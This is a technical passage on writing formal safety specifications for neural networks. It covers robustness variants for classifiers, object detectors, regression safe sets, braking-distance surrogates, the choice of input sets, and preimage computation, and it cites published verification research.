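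A margin at x0 can sometimes prove robustness without a search. If the difference y_c − y_j changes by at most K per unit of input distance, a lead of d over label j cannot disappear within a distance of d/K. For example, with K = 20, a lead of 4 keeps c ahead of j out to a distance of 0.2. The smallest such distance over all rival labels is a radius within which the label cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this radius a certificate, which the classifier can supply without a separate verifier. K is often much larger than the network's actual rate of change, so the true radius may be larger.

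### Variants of local robustness

Many variants keep the ball and change the output condition. The table compares them with ordinary local robustness, which requires the label to stay c. "Not comparable" means either property can hold without the other.

| Variant | What must hold for every input in the ball | Compared with an unchanged label |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | The label stays c, or the new label's confidence is below τ | Weaker |
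| Strong | If the confidence at x0 was at least τ1, the label stays c with confidence above τ2 | Stronger when the confidence at x0 is high enough |
| Smooth | The confidence in c stays within τ percentage points of its value at x0 | Not comparable |
| Bounded score change | The output vector moves by at most δ | Not comparable |
| Top-k | The set of the k best labels stays the same | Not comparable for k > 1 |
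| Relaxed top-K | For some k up to K, the set of the k best labels stays the same | Weaker |
| Affinity | For some k, the set of the k best labels stays the same and lies within a permitted group | Weaker if every label belongs to a group |

The relaxed, strong and smooth variants, as given here, come from Afzal and colleagues. In one of their examples, a network changed its answer for a horse to "deer", but with only 24 percent confidence. Relaxed robustness with an 80 percent threshold ignores such errors. In another, the answer stayed "ship" but the confidence fell from 96 to 22 percent, which violates strong robustness. Smoothness also rejects large increases in confidence, which matters if another program uses the confidence value but not if the system uses only the label.

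Strong robustness constrains a classifier only when its confidence on the original image reaches a threshold, τ1, so the property can hold automatically if the threshold is too high. Afzal and colleagues initially set τ1 at about 57 percent, and all their handwritten-digit cases passed automatically because no original image reached that level. They then ran a separate analysis with τ1 at 22 percent. Including the automatic passes in a count of proved properties would make the count misleading.

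Casadio and colleagues use "standard robustness" to mean a bounded change in scores, while Afzal and colleagues use it to mean an unchanged label. A reader who confuses the two could badly misjudge a network, because bounding the scores doesn't always fix the label. If each score moves by at most δ, the gap between two scores can shrink by 2δ, so the label is guaranteed not to change only if its original lead exceeds 2δ. Casadio and colleagues trained networks to limit how fast their scores change, then used a verifier to check both properties. On images of clothing, the verifier proved the bounded change for every image but the right label for only 34 percent. On road signs, it proved the bounded change for 97 percent and the right label for 4.5 percent.

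Leino and Fredrikson show that a classifier can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-k robust, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same. Suppose three labels score 10, 5 and 4.9, and each score can move by 1 within the ball. The top label cannot change, but the second and third can swap places, which changes the set of the top two. Requiring "stop" to stay in the top two is a different condition, because it lets the other label vary.

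Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed top-K version is weaker, but its formula differs slightly from their explanation of it. Suppose K is 2 and the original ranking is stop, yield, 80. One nearby image gives stop, 80, yield, which keeps the top label. Another gives yield, stop, 80, which keeps the top two as a set. Both satisfy the formula because k, the number of top labels kept as a set, may differ from image to image. Their explanation requires one k for the whole ball, and no single k works here. Their certification method proves this stricter version, while Afzal and colleagues encode the formula.

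For affinity robustness, the person writing the specification supplies the groups of labels that the network may confuse. For a safety specification, these groups should depend on what happens after a mistake. Leino and Fredrikson suggest, among other options, grouping labels for things that look alike. That can be reasonable for leopards and jaguars, but speed limit signs for 80 and 120 also look alike, and confusing them is dangerous.

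Afzal and colleagues express all these label and confidence variants in a single grammar. Each condition consists of comparisons between zero and linear expressions in the outputs, such as 2y_1 − y_3 + 4, joined with "and", "or" and "not". All the road-sign conditions in the first table can be written this way directly. Conditions on confidence can too, once the softmax formula is replaced with differences between scores.

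A weaker condition in this grammar can be harder to prove. In tests with k and K set to 2, their verifier proved ordinary robustness in 71.65 percent of cases and ran out of time in 12.66 percent. For relaxed top-K robustness, it proved 58.48 percent and ran out of time in 32.15 percent, although every network that satisfies the ordinary property also satisfies the relaxed one. The extra "and" and "or" operations made the search harder. It can therefore make sense to try the stricter, simpler condition first and the weaker one only where that fails.

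### An object detector

An object detector finds objects in an image and draws a box around each, so it returns many answers at once. The competition includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Its network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, divides it into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. Each box has a position, a confidence score and scores for the possible labels.

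The hazard is that a small change to the image makes an object disappear from the output. As Ladner and colleagues describe the condition, at least one box must still report the object with enough confidence:

for some box b: confidence_b > t and the label of b is c

The "for some" stands for an "or" over 845 boxes, and the label condition is the required-label predicate applied to the scores of one box. The unsafe set contains the outputs in which every box fails. *ROSAR* (2024), which concerns detectors for sonar images, requires one particular box to keep both its label and a high enough score. This stricter condition fails if the detector reports the object through a neighbouring box instead.

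The simplified condition doesn't limit how far the box may move or how many false alarms the detector may raise. A network that reported a pedestrian in every cell would satisfy it for images of pedestrians. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller definition for images with one object. The detector must output exactly one box, with the right label and a high enough score, and the box must overlap the true one sufficiently. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In one of the paper's examples, a small change to an image of a runway reduced the overlap from 0.89 to 0.11. The simplified condition could still hold there, although the box is mostly in the wrong place.

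The benchmark also applies its condition to the network's raw output. Real detectors then run non-maximum suppression, which discards overlapping and low-confidence boxes and could mistakenly remove the box that satisfied the condition. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* includes this step in its analysis of disappearing objects, but its guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover every input in the ball.

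## Writing the condition for a regressor

A regressor's outputs are quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, so its safety condition usually compares them with physical limits. Some limits apply to one output, some to a combination of outputs, and some change with the input.

### Shapes of the safe set

Suppose a network drives a car by choosing a steering angle s, in degrees with left positive, and a speed v in metres per second. In a simple model of a car, the sideways acceleration is v² · tan(s) / L, where L is the distance between the axles. If L is 2.7 metres and the acceleration must not exceed 4 metres per second squared in either direction, v² · tan(s) must stay between −10.8 and 10.8. The last row of the table states this condition, and the rows above it state conditions with simpler shapes.

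| Shape | Output predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ v ≤ 17 | A speed limit |
| Box | 0 ≤ v ≤ 17 and −30 ≤ s ≤ 30 | A separate limit on each output |
| Half-space | v + 0.4s ≤ 11.5 | Each extra degree of left steering lowers the speed limit by 0.4 |
| Polytope | v ≥ 0 and v + 0.4s ≤ 11.5 and v − 0.4s ≤ 11.5 | The same trade-off for left and right turns |
| Union | The polytope, or (0 ≤ v ≤ 17 and −2 ≤ s ≤ 2) | Higher speeds allowed when driving nearly straight |
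| Curved region | −10.8 ≤ v² · tan(s) ≤ 10.8 | The limit on sideways acceleration |

A box limits each output separately, so it cannot express a trade-off between them. This one allows 30 degrees of steering at 17 metres per second, and under the model, that gives a sideways acceleration of more than six times gravity. A half-space bounds a weighted sum of several outputs, which lets it express a trade-off. A polytope is the intersection of several half-spaces, and the one in the table is a triangle.

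The triangle lies entirely inside the curved region, so any output proved to be in the triangle also meets the acceleration limit. But the triangle caps the speed at 11.5 metres per second, about 41 kilometres per hour, even on a straight road. The union raises the cap to 17 metres per second when the steering angle is within 2 degrees of straight. A counterexample can still be a false alarm, as with the linear conditions on confidence. For example, a steering angle of 3 degrees at 14 metres per second is outside the union but safe. The limits on power flow in an electricity grid are also curved.

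Xiang and colleagues used a box as the set of allowed outputs for a network that predicts the position (x, y) of a robot arm's hand from its two joint angles. With both angles between 60 and 120 degrees, the prediction had to satisfy −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17. Their verifier proved this in 0.27 seconds. The box limits the predicted position, which may differ from the real one, so a safety claim about the hand also needs a bound on the network's error. If neither coordinate of the prediction is ever off by more than e, the real hand stays inside the box widened by e on every side.

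### A forbidden box

People often describe a hazard as a combination of outputs, such as a sharp turn at speed. For left turns, the unsafe set might be

s ≥ 10 and v ≥ 8

and the safe set is then "s < 10 or v < 8". Steering 2 degrees at 17 metres per second is safe, and so is steering 30 degrees at 3 metres per second. Halfway between them is 16 degrees at 10 metres per second, which is in the forbidden box. The safe set is therefore not convex.

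Software outside the verifier can turn two safe outputs into an unsafe command if it smooths the car's commands by averaging successive outputs. The condition should then apply to the smoothed command, because that is what moves the car.

Non-convex safe sets also take more work to check, as the road-sign conditions showed. Xiang and colleagues tested a small random network with two outputs that must not both be 1 or more. Their verifier split the input set into 4,095 pieces, with the smallest pieces where the outputs came close to the forbidden region. An earlier method using equal-sized pieces needed 111,556.

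The forbidden box for the car doesn't cover right turns, which need a second box, s ≤ −10 and v ≥ 8. It also allows a steering angle of 5 degrees at 15 metres per second, although the sideways acceleration is then 7.3, well above the limit of 4. When a simple shape replaces a complicated one, any error should make a forbidden region too large or a safe set too small.

### When only one direction of error is dangerous

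Some aircraft have a system that warns the crew if the runway is too short for them to stop. A detailed physical model, called the reference model, can calculate the braking distance, but it needs too much memory and computing time to run on board. Engineers can instead train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate it. If the surrogate's estimate is too high, the crew may abandon a safe landing, but if it is too low, they may land and run off the end of the runway. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) therefore treats the surrogate as safe if it overestimates the reference model.

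Let f(x) be the network's estimate, d(x) the reference distance and R the length of the runway. The system warns the crew to go around, meaning to abandon the landing, if f(x) > R. The safety condition is

f(x) ≥ d(x) for every x in the input set

If the reference distance exceeds the runway length, so does the estimate, and the crew gets a warning. This holds for every runway length, so one proof covers all runways. But the guarantee depends on the reference model's accuracy. If that model underestimates the distance on a wet runway, the network may too.

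A network that always outputs a million metres satisfies the condition. To keep the network useful, engineers can add an upper limit:

f(x) ≤ d(x) + m

A warning then implies that d(x) > R − m. With a 2,500-metre runway and m = 300, unnecessary warnings can occur only when the reference distance is between 2,200 and 2,500 metres. Stating the two limits as separate properties helps keep readers from mistaking an unnecessary warning for a missed overrun.

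Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a 2025 talk at Airbus, uses a toy network for this task. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. The last layer compares the estimated distance D with a runway length of 2,500 by producing two scores:

LANDING = 2500 − D and GO AROUND = D − 2500

The higher score determines the network's advice, which is to land when D is below 2,500. Urban's example property lets all six scaled inputs range from −1 to 1 and requires LANDING to have the higher score.

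This property rules out unnecessary go-arounds but not overruns. If the input set contained a case in which the aircraft could not stop in time, the property would require the dangerous answer. A property meant to prevent overruns should cover the cases in which d(x) > 2500 and require GO AROUND to win in all of them.

The talk also shows how a crude analysis can raise a false alarm. Tracking the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron separately puts D between 0 and about 5,586, a range too wide to prove the property. A closer calculation with the same weights shows that D stays below 2,100 on the whole input set, so the property holds.

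Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so a surrogate tends to underestimate about half the time. In Ducoffe's braking-distance tests, it did so in 55 percent of cases. A simple remedy is to add a constant to every estimate, large enough to cover the worst underestimate found in a separate set of examples. This raised the root-mean-square error from about 2.3 to between 10 and 12, with the smallest increase when the added constant was accounted for during training.

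With 181,000 examples, the method guarantees with very high confidence that the network underestimates in at most 4 of 10,000 cases. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, on which this method is based, defines safety as overestimating the reference with high probability. This condition is weaker than requiring f(x) ≥ d(x) for every x. The guarantee also depends on how the examples were drawn. If they include few short, icy runways, the network could underestimate in most of those cases and still meet the guarantee.

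### A bound that depends on the input

The condition f(x) ≥ d(x) is not an output predicate, because d(x) varies with the input. An estimate of 1,500 metres is safe when the reference distance is 1,400 metres and unsafe when it is 1,600, so no fixed set of outputs matches the condition for every input.

One solution is to divide the input set into small ranges and use a constant bound in each. Suppose that braking distance depends only on speed and equals v²/4, with v in metres per second. Between 60 and 62 metres per second, it rises from 900 to 961 metres. The following property has an ordinary output predicate and implies the original condition on that range:

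if 60 ≤ v ≤ 62, then f(v) ≥ 961

At 60 metres per second, the condition requires 61 metres more than necessary. Ending the speed range at 61 metres per second cuts the excess to about 30 metres, but covering the original range then takes two properties. With six inputs, dividing each input's range into ten parts gives a million boxes.

The bound of 961 is valid because braking distance rises with speed, so its largest value is at the top of the range. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use the same idea when the reference never decreases as any input increases. They also build the network so that it never decreases, mainly by keeping its weights non-negative. Each input box then has a lowest corner a and a highest corner b, and it is enough to check that f(a) ≥ d(b). For any x in the box,

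f(x) ≥ f(a) ≥ d(b) ≥ d(x)

One comparison per box therefore replaces a search through all the inputs in it.

Gauffriau and colleagues tried this on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but overestimated the reference in only 65.1 percent of tests. A network trained on reference values raised by 300 overestimated the original reference in every test, with a typical error of 302.6, but had no proof that it always would. The network with a proof had a typical error of 309.3, only 6.7 higher, although an addition smaller than 300 might also have passed every test. They considered this accuracy acceptable for their application, in which the aircraft takes a certain action only if the estimate shows that it is safe, so overestimates make the aircraft take the action less often.

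Another approach is to treat the difference f(x) − d(x) as the output and require it to be at least zero. Ducoffe's 2022 slides show guaranteed lower and upper limits on this difference. A lower limit above zero proves that the network is safe, and the upper limit shows how much unnecessary distance it might add. For a network with several outputs, each with its own lower bound l_i(x) and upper bound u_i(x), all the requirements fit into one:

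the largest of all the values l_i(x) − y_i and y_i − u_i(x) is at most 0

Ducoffe (2024) uses this form for surrogates at Airbus. The bounds can also come from a simpler controller. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay within a margin of a linear function of its inputs. In each case, the bounds must be in a form the verifier can process alongside the network.

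### Remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace supplied the verification competition with three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. The estimates support maintenance on the ground, according to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a project page of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each network takes 400 to 800 input numbers, which come from sensor readings over time. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) formalise requirements for such a network as properties that verifiers can check.

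The benchmark's "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For example, an engineer might require an estimate of 0 to 50 hours whenever the vibration readings are typical of a badly worn bearing. The upper limit is for safety, since an estimate that is too high could leave a failing bearing in service. The lower limit is there to avoid early replacement. For braking distance, the dangerous error is instead an estimate that is too low.

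If-then properties can also contradict each other. Suppose one requires an estimate of 0 to 50 hours when a temperature is at least 80 degrees, and another requires 100 to 200 hours when it is at most 80. No network satisfies both, because at exactly 80 degrees its estimate would have to lie in both ranges. Changing "at most 80" to "below 80" does not help, because these networks are continuous and their output cannot jump from 50 to 100 at a single temperature. The writer has to leave a gap between the input ranges or let the output ranges overlap.

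The robustness properties cover changes to a recorded input x0. For a regressor, such a property typically has the form

f(x0) − δ ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x0) + δ

Since f(x0) is a known number, this condition is an interval on the output. The writer has to choose δ because a regressor's output, unlike a classifier's label, usually changes a little whenever the input does. In the Collins properties, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 percent, but these percentages are not the permitted error in the estimated life. The benchmark also includes monotonicity properties, which concern whether the estimate rises or falls when inputs shift.

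### Databases and video streams

The NN4Sys benchmark, also described by Kaulen and colleagues, contains twelve networks for computer systems. Two predict where a database stores a record, four estimate how many records a query will match, and six help choose the quality of a video stream. The specifications limit the prediction error of every network, and those for the query and video networks also require monotonicity.

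The storage networks, called learned indexes, predict a record's position in a sorted list from its key, such as an account number. Their specifications pair each input interval with an output interval and require the predicted position for every key in the first to lie in the second. Each pair is an ordinary property, and together the pairs approximate a bound that depends on the key.

The choice of output interval needs care. Suppose the keys in one input interval belong to positions 1,000 to 1,040, and the prediction may be off by at most 100 places. Simply widening the range of positions by 100 gives 900 to 1,140. But the network could then predict 1,140 for the record at position 1,000, an error of 140. To guarantee an error of at most 100 for every key, the output has to be within 100 of both ends:

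940 ≤ y ≤ 1,100

If the positions in one input interval spanned more than 200 places, no output would be close enough to both ends, and every network would fail the condition. The writer would have to divide the keys into smaller intervals.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should be the largest error the surrounding system can handle. If a database searches 100 places on either side of the predicted position, an error of more than 100 can make it miss a record that exists. The tolerance is therefore 100, however accurate the network is on average. Engineers could allow larger errors by widening the search, but each lookup would be slower.

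For braking distance, the margin might be a percentage. Suppose the warning system adds 15 percent to the estimate before comparing it with the runway. The network then only needs to satisfy

1.15 · f(x) ≥ d(x)

so an estimate of 1,500 metres is acceptable for a reference distance of up to 1,725. But if the 15 percent was meant to cover late braking or a wet runway, the network's error cannot use it up as well. The specification should state how much of the margin belongs to the network and how much to other sources of error.

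A fixed tolerance may also suit some inputs and not others. An error of 20 hours hardly matters for a bearing with 2,000 hours left but could be dangerous for one with 25. A tolerance of 10 percent of the true remaining life would allow errors of up to 200 hours for the first bearing and 2.5 hours for the second. The bound then depends on the input again, and the writer can approximate it with if-then ranges.

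To check whether a tolerance is too loose, engineers can work out what the surrounding system would do with the worst allowed output. In the database example, a predicted position of 1,140 passes the looser condition, but the search would start at 1,040 and miss the record at position 1,000. A tolerance may also be too loose if a useless network passes, such as one that gives the same answer for every input.

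A tolerance that is too tight often rejects the reference data. If identical bearings under identical conditions differ in life by 40 hours, no single estimate can be within 5 hours of every bearing's life. Engineers can check for this before running a verifier by testing the reference values against the condition. Counterexamples that specialists consistently judge harmless also suggest that the tolerance is too tight, although the specialists should be able to point to the margin that makes them harmless.

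Widening the tolerance until a failed proof succeeds may produce a true statement about the network, but the system might not be able to withstand an error that large. Benchmark tolerances have a similar limitation. For the power-grid networks in the competition, the designers adjusted the permitted violation according to whether a simple automated attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark challenging for verifiers, but it does not establish how large a violation a real grid could withstand.

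## Choosing the inputs the condition must cover

The same output predicate can be trivial, useful or impossible to satisfy, depending on the input set. Property 3 for the aircraft networks forbids the advice "clear of conflict" (COC). This rules out a dangerous answer if the input set contains encounters with an intruder close ahead. Every network satisfies the predicate if the input set is empty. If the set contains all possible encounters, no network can satisfy both this predicate and property 6, which requires COC when the intruder is far away.

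### Inputs with a physical meaning

When the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, the writer can give a range for each, but a small slip can leave the input set empty. If someone types 3.15 instead of 3.10 as the lower limit for the intruder's heading, no heading qualifies, because headings end at π, about 3.1416. Swapping the ends of a range has the same effect, because no distance is at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500. The property is then vacuously true, and a verifier can correctly report it as proved, however bad the network's advice is.

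To check for an empty input set, the writer can temporarily replace the output predicate with one that no output satisfies, such as "y < 0 and y > 0". Every input in the set is then a counterexample, so if the verifier still reports a proof, the set is empty.

An input set can also contain points that match no real situation. For example, if someone enters a distance range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet without scaling it, and the networks expect scaled inputs, the property covers intruders about 17,000 to 20,500 miles away. The replacement test does not catch this error because the set is not empty. Checking against recorded data does catch it, because a close head-on encounter from a simulator or flight log should fall inside the ranges but does not.

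Some input sets mix real situations with meaningless ones. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 1 or 0. Writers usually let it range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes values such as 0.97 that mean neither yes nor no. A proof over the interval covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be harmless. Writing "x = 0 or x = 1" removes the meaningless values but increases computing time, because ten such inputs already have 1,024 combinations.

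The exact edge of the input set matters too. The small network that returns the larger of its two inputs satisfies y ≤ 0.9 when neither input exceeds 0.9. The input (0.90005, 0) violates the predicate but lies just outside the set. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers began checking the inputs of counterexamples with no tolerance.

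### Why images resist a formula

If a car must detect every pedestrian, the input set should contain all images with a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, so no formula defines this set.

Letting each pixel take any value in its range does not help, because nearly all the resulting images look like noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this choice always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture.

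Most work therefore uses the same input sets as local robustness, which are small balls around images with known labels. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the union of such balls around the training images as the usual stand-in for the inputs a network will receive in use.

These balls cover a tiny fraction of the input space. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. A ball of radius 0.05 is a box with sides of at most 0.1, so it fills at most 10^−784 of the space. The balls around all 60,000 training images together fill at most 6 × 10^−780 of it.

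Most of the uncovered space is noise, so the share of new digits that fall inside a ball around a training image matters more. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that 0 percent of MNIST's test images do. For one test image of a "1", the closest training image is 0.5294 away, measured by the pixel that differs most, while the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05.

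A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues found an image that the network misread as an "8", and it lies only 0.2 from that same training image. Any ball large enough to reach the test image therefore contains a counterexample. At a radius of 0.5, no network can meet the requirements, because every ball contains the grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5. A ball around a "1" and a ball around a "7" then require different labels for that same image. At the other extreme, a ball of radius 0 contains only one image, so checking it amounts to a single test run.

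The radius should therefore come from something measurable, such as camera noise. A proof then covers that noise on those images, but not skid marks on a runway or a change in lighting, which can alter many pixels by large amounts.

### Images from a generative model

Another network can draw the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The controller receives 128 grey pixels, and it is impractical to describe every set of 128 values that looks like a runway, so they trained a generator that draws a runway image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The other two capture remaining variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.

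Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, each with an obvious range. The training images covered positions up to 11 metres and headings up to 30 degrees from the centreline, and the other two inputs run from −1 to 1. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centreline for every image the generator can produce.

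The proof rests on one unproven assumption, that the generator can produce every image the camera will see. To test this, the researchers used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. The test matters because a generator that misses some of what the camera will see makes the proof easier. They tried two ways of training a generator simple enough to verify, and one showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator's images vary too little. They tested only the training images, which came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

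The system also had to be small. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier proof replaced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels with grey images of 8 by 16, and the original generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

The verification competition includes a similar benchmark, cGAN, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces an image of a vehicle ahead at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. A property can require the estimate to stay close to the input distance. If the property fails, the fault may lie in either network, because the generator may have placed the vehicle at the wrong distance.

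The competition's distribution-shift benchmark starts from a fixed image of a digit. Its generative model has learned only to shear, or slant, the digit, and a short vector z controls the result. The input set is a ball of z values instead of pixel values. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), the source of the method, requires the classifier to give the correct label to every image the model can produce from that ball.

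*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the method and the conditions under which the generated images match the real change. If training has made the model's error small enough, then with high probability every real changed image lies within a small distance β of some generated one. The classifier could therefore be right on every generated image and still be wrong on a real one at distance β. To rule this out, the property would also have to cover a ball of radius β around each generated image.

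### Images from a simulator

A simulator's settings have meanings that the writer can use directly, such as the number of pedestrians and where they stand. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose putting the simulator inside the property. Let g be the simulator, s its settings and f the network. The requirement then has the form

f(g(s)) is safe for every s in the chosen ranges

If the ranges of s place a pedestrian in the road, the output predicate can require braking.

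They also suggest splitting the driving network into a perception part and a decision part. The perception part must recover the relevant settings from the image to within a tolerance. The decision part takes only those settings as input, so engineers can verify it separately for each country's traffic rules without repeating the proof for the perception part.

The paper's experiment used images far simpler than road scenes. Obstacles were single white pixels on a black image, and the network had to output "change direction" exactly when an obstacle lay in the bottom half. At 9 by 9 pixels there are 2^81 such images, about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to test individually. The abstract states that the proof succeeded, but the paper postpones the results to a later version. The example also avoids the hardest step, encoding a simulator, because an obstacle is just a white pixel and the writer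 can define the input set directly. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and a verifier needs all its calculations as formulas.

Anyone relying on such a proof has to trust that the simulated images look enough like real ones and that the simulator's settings cover the situations a car will meet. For example, if the simulator has no white lorries against a bright sky, the property doesn't cover them.

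### A learned detector of the input condition

Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that a network from Audi never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. The network reads a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for the car to follow. Since nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, they trained a small classifier to recognise right bends.

The classifier takes as input the values of neurons in a layer near the network's output, instead of the image. The verifier then searches for values of that layer for which the classifier outputs "bends right" and the rest of the network steers far left. If there are none, no image can produce that combination. The verifier can skip the earlier layers, which makes the check feasible for a large network.

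Allowing every possible value in the chosen layer would include values that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the values that occurred on the training images and defined a region containing them. If a neuron had ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it would stay in that range. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever an image produces values outside the region, because the proof does not apply there.

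With this method they could prove that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never steers straight ahead there. They suspected that the network itself was the cause of the failed proof. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier was little better than chance. Layers near the output tend to keep only the information used to compute it, so information about these conditions may already be lost.

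The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every image. To allow for errors, Cheng and colleagues let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. They then claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ. This figure can hide a high miss rate, because γ is a share of all images. If right-hand bends appear in 10 percent of images and γ is 2 percent, the guarantee holds with probability 98 percent, even though the classifier misses one bend in five. Engineers should therefore also report the share of right-hand bends that the classifier misses.

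### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues define the input set through the network's neurons. A ReLU neuron is on if it outputs a positive number and off if it outputs zero. For the digit "1", they list the neurons that are on for at least 99 percent of the training images of a "1", and those that are off for at least 99 percent. This list is the activation pattern, and the input set contains every image for which all the listed neurons are in their listed states. Lowering the 99 percent threshold adds neurons to the list and so shrinks the input set.

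| Threshold | Test images of "1" that follow the pattern, out of 1,135 | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 99% | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With the 100 percent threshold, the verifier found counterexamples even within a distance of 0.2 from the earlier training image. With the 99 percent threshold, it proved that the network labels every image that follows the pattern as a "1", however far it is from the training data. The pattern covers 84 percent of the test images of a "1", while the balls contain none of them. At the same threshold, the patterns for the other digits matched between 71 and 82 percent of their test images.

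Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven digit images for which the 2021 competition had produced counterexamples. When they limited the input set to images that also followed the 99 percent pattern, the verifier proved robustness for six of the seven at a radius of 0.3. They repeated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with seven images that had counterexamples at a radius of 0.012. With a 90 percent pattern, the verifier verified three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, ten times larger. Each CIFAR-10 proof rules out only one wrong label.

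These proofs succeed because the pattern excludes the original counterexamples. The larger balls still contain those counterexamples, and an attacker can still use them. A system that relies on such a proof therefore has to check each new image against the pattern and treat any that does not match as unproved. This check adds little computation, since the network computes the neuron values anyway.

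This approach still relies on the unproven assumption that the pattern represents the digit. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a reasonable machine-checkable definition of "1", but it comes from the network under test. If the network has learned to recognise a "1" by some irrelevant feature, the pattern may depend on that feature too. Retraining also changes the pattern, so proofs for the old and new networks cover different input sets and are not directly comparable.

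### Starting from the forbidden outputs

Engineers can fix an input set and check its outputs, or they can start from the unsafe set of outputs and look for the inputs that lead to it, which form its preimage. A property holds exactly when no point in the input set is in this preimage.

For the network that returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, consider the unsafe set y > 0.9. Its preimage is the 19 percent of the input square where at least one input exceeds 0.9, an L-shaped region along two edges. Methods that enclose the preimage in a single convex shape also include inputs outside it, and even the smallest such shape covers 59.5 percent of the square. Splitting the square at x1 = 0.9 cuts the L into two rectangles, and enclosing each one separately gives the exact preimage.

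Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, build such enclosures for larger networks with a method called INVPROP. For a chosen direction in the input space, INVPROP computes a limit that no input in the preimage can pass, which defines a half-space containing the preimage. The half-spaces for many directions intersect in a region that contains every dangerous input. INVPROP computes ranges for the neurons from both the input limits and the output condition, and tightens them repeatedly, whereas ordinary verifiers mostly work forwards from the inputs.

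One test of INVPROP used a network steering a simple object, described by its position and velocity, that could collide with an obstacle. When the collision was traced back over up to ten steps, INVPROP's region had 1.46 times the volume of the true one. The previous best method produced a region about 4,000 times too large and took 43 seconds, compared with 18 for INVPROP. On a six-dimensional model of a drone, INVPROP took about a third as long as the earlier method. Its region was 257 times smaller according to the paper's text, although the volumes in the paper's table differ by a factor of about 2,570.

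Preimages can also show where a network is confident. Kotha and colleagues trained a small classifier with two ordinary labels and an extra score for unfamiliar inputs. They computed a region containing every input for which an ordinary label scored higher than the extra score. After they split the input space into four parts, this region was only 14 percent larger than the exact one. An engineer can inspect such a region to see whether the classifier gives confident answers far from its training data.

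The output condition can also speed up ordinary proofs. On the competition's simplified object detector, 116 properties were too hard to prove immediately. An existing verifier proved 48 of them within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP let it prove 6 more. Kotha and colleagues expect the method to struggle with complicated shapes when there are many inputs, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the network's depth.

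An enclosure that is too large still works for avoiding danger, because every input outside it is safe. To certify a region as safe, engineers need one that lies wholly inside the preimage of the safe set. In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) looked for such regions by starting from one input and relaxing its activation pattern. On a small network that predicts diabetes, their regions contained more training examples than an earlier method's for 50 of 127 starting points, and the same number for 41.

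*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both kinds of region. For nine networks that give vertical collision avoidance advice to aircraft, an exact method took about 6,363 seconds on average and needed 131 polytopes to describe the preimage. PREMAP took about 11 seconds and used 15 polytopes, all inside the preimage, to cover roughly 91 percent of it.

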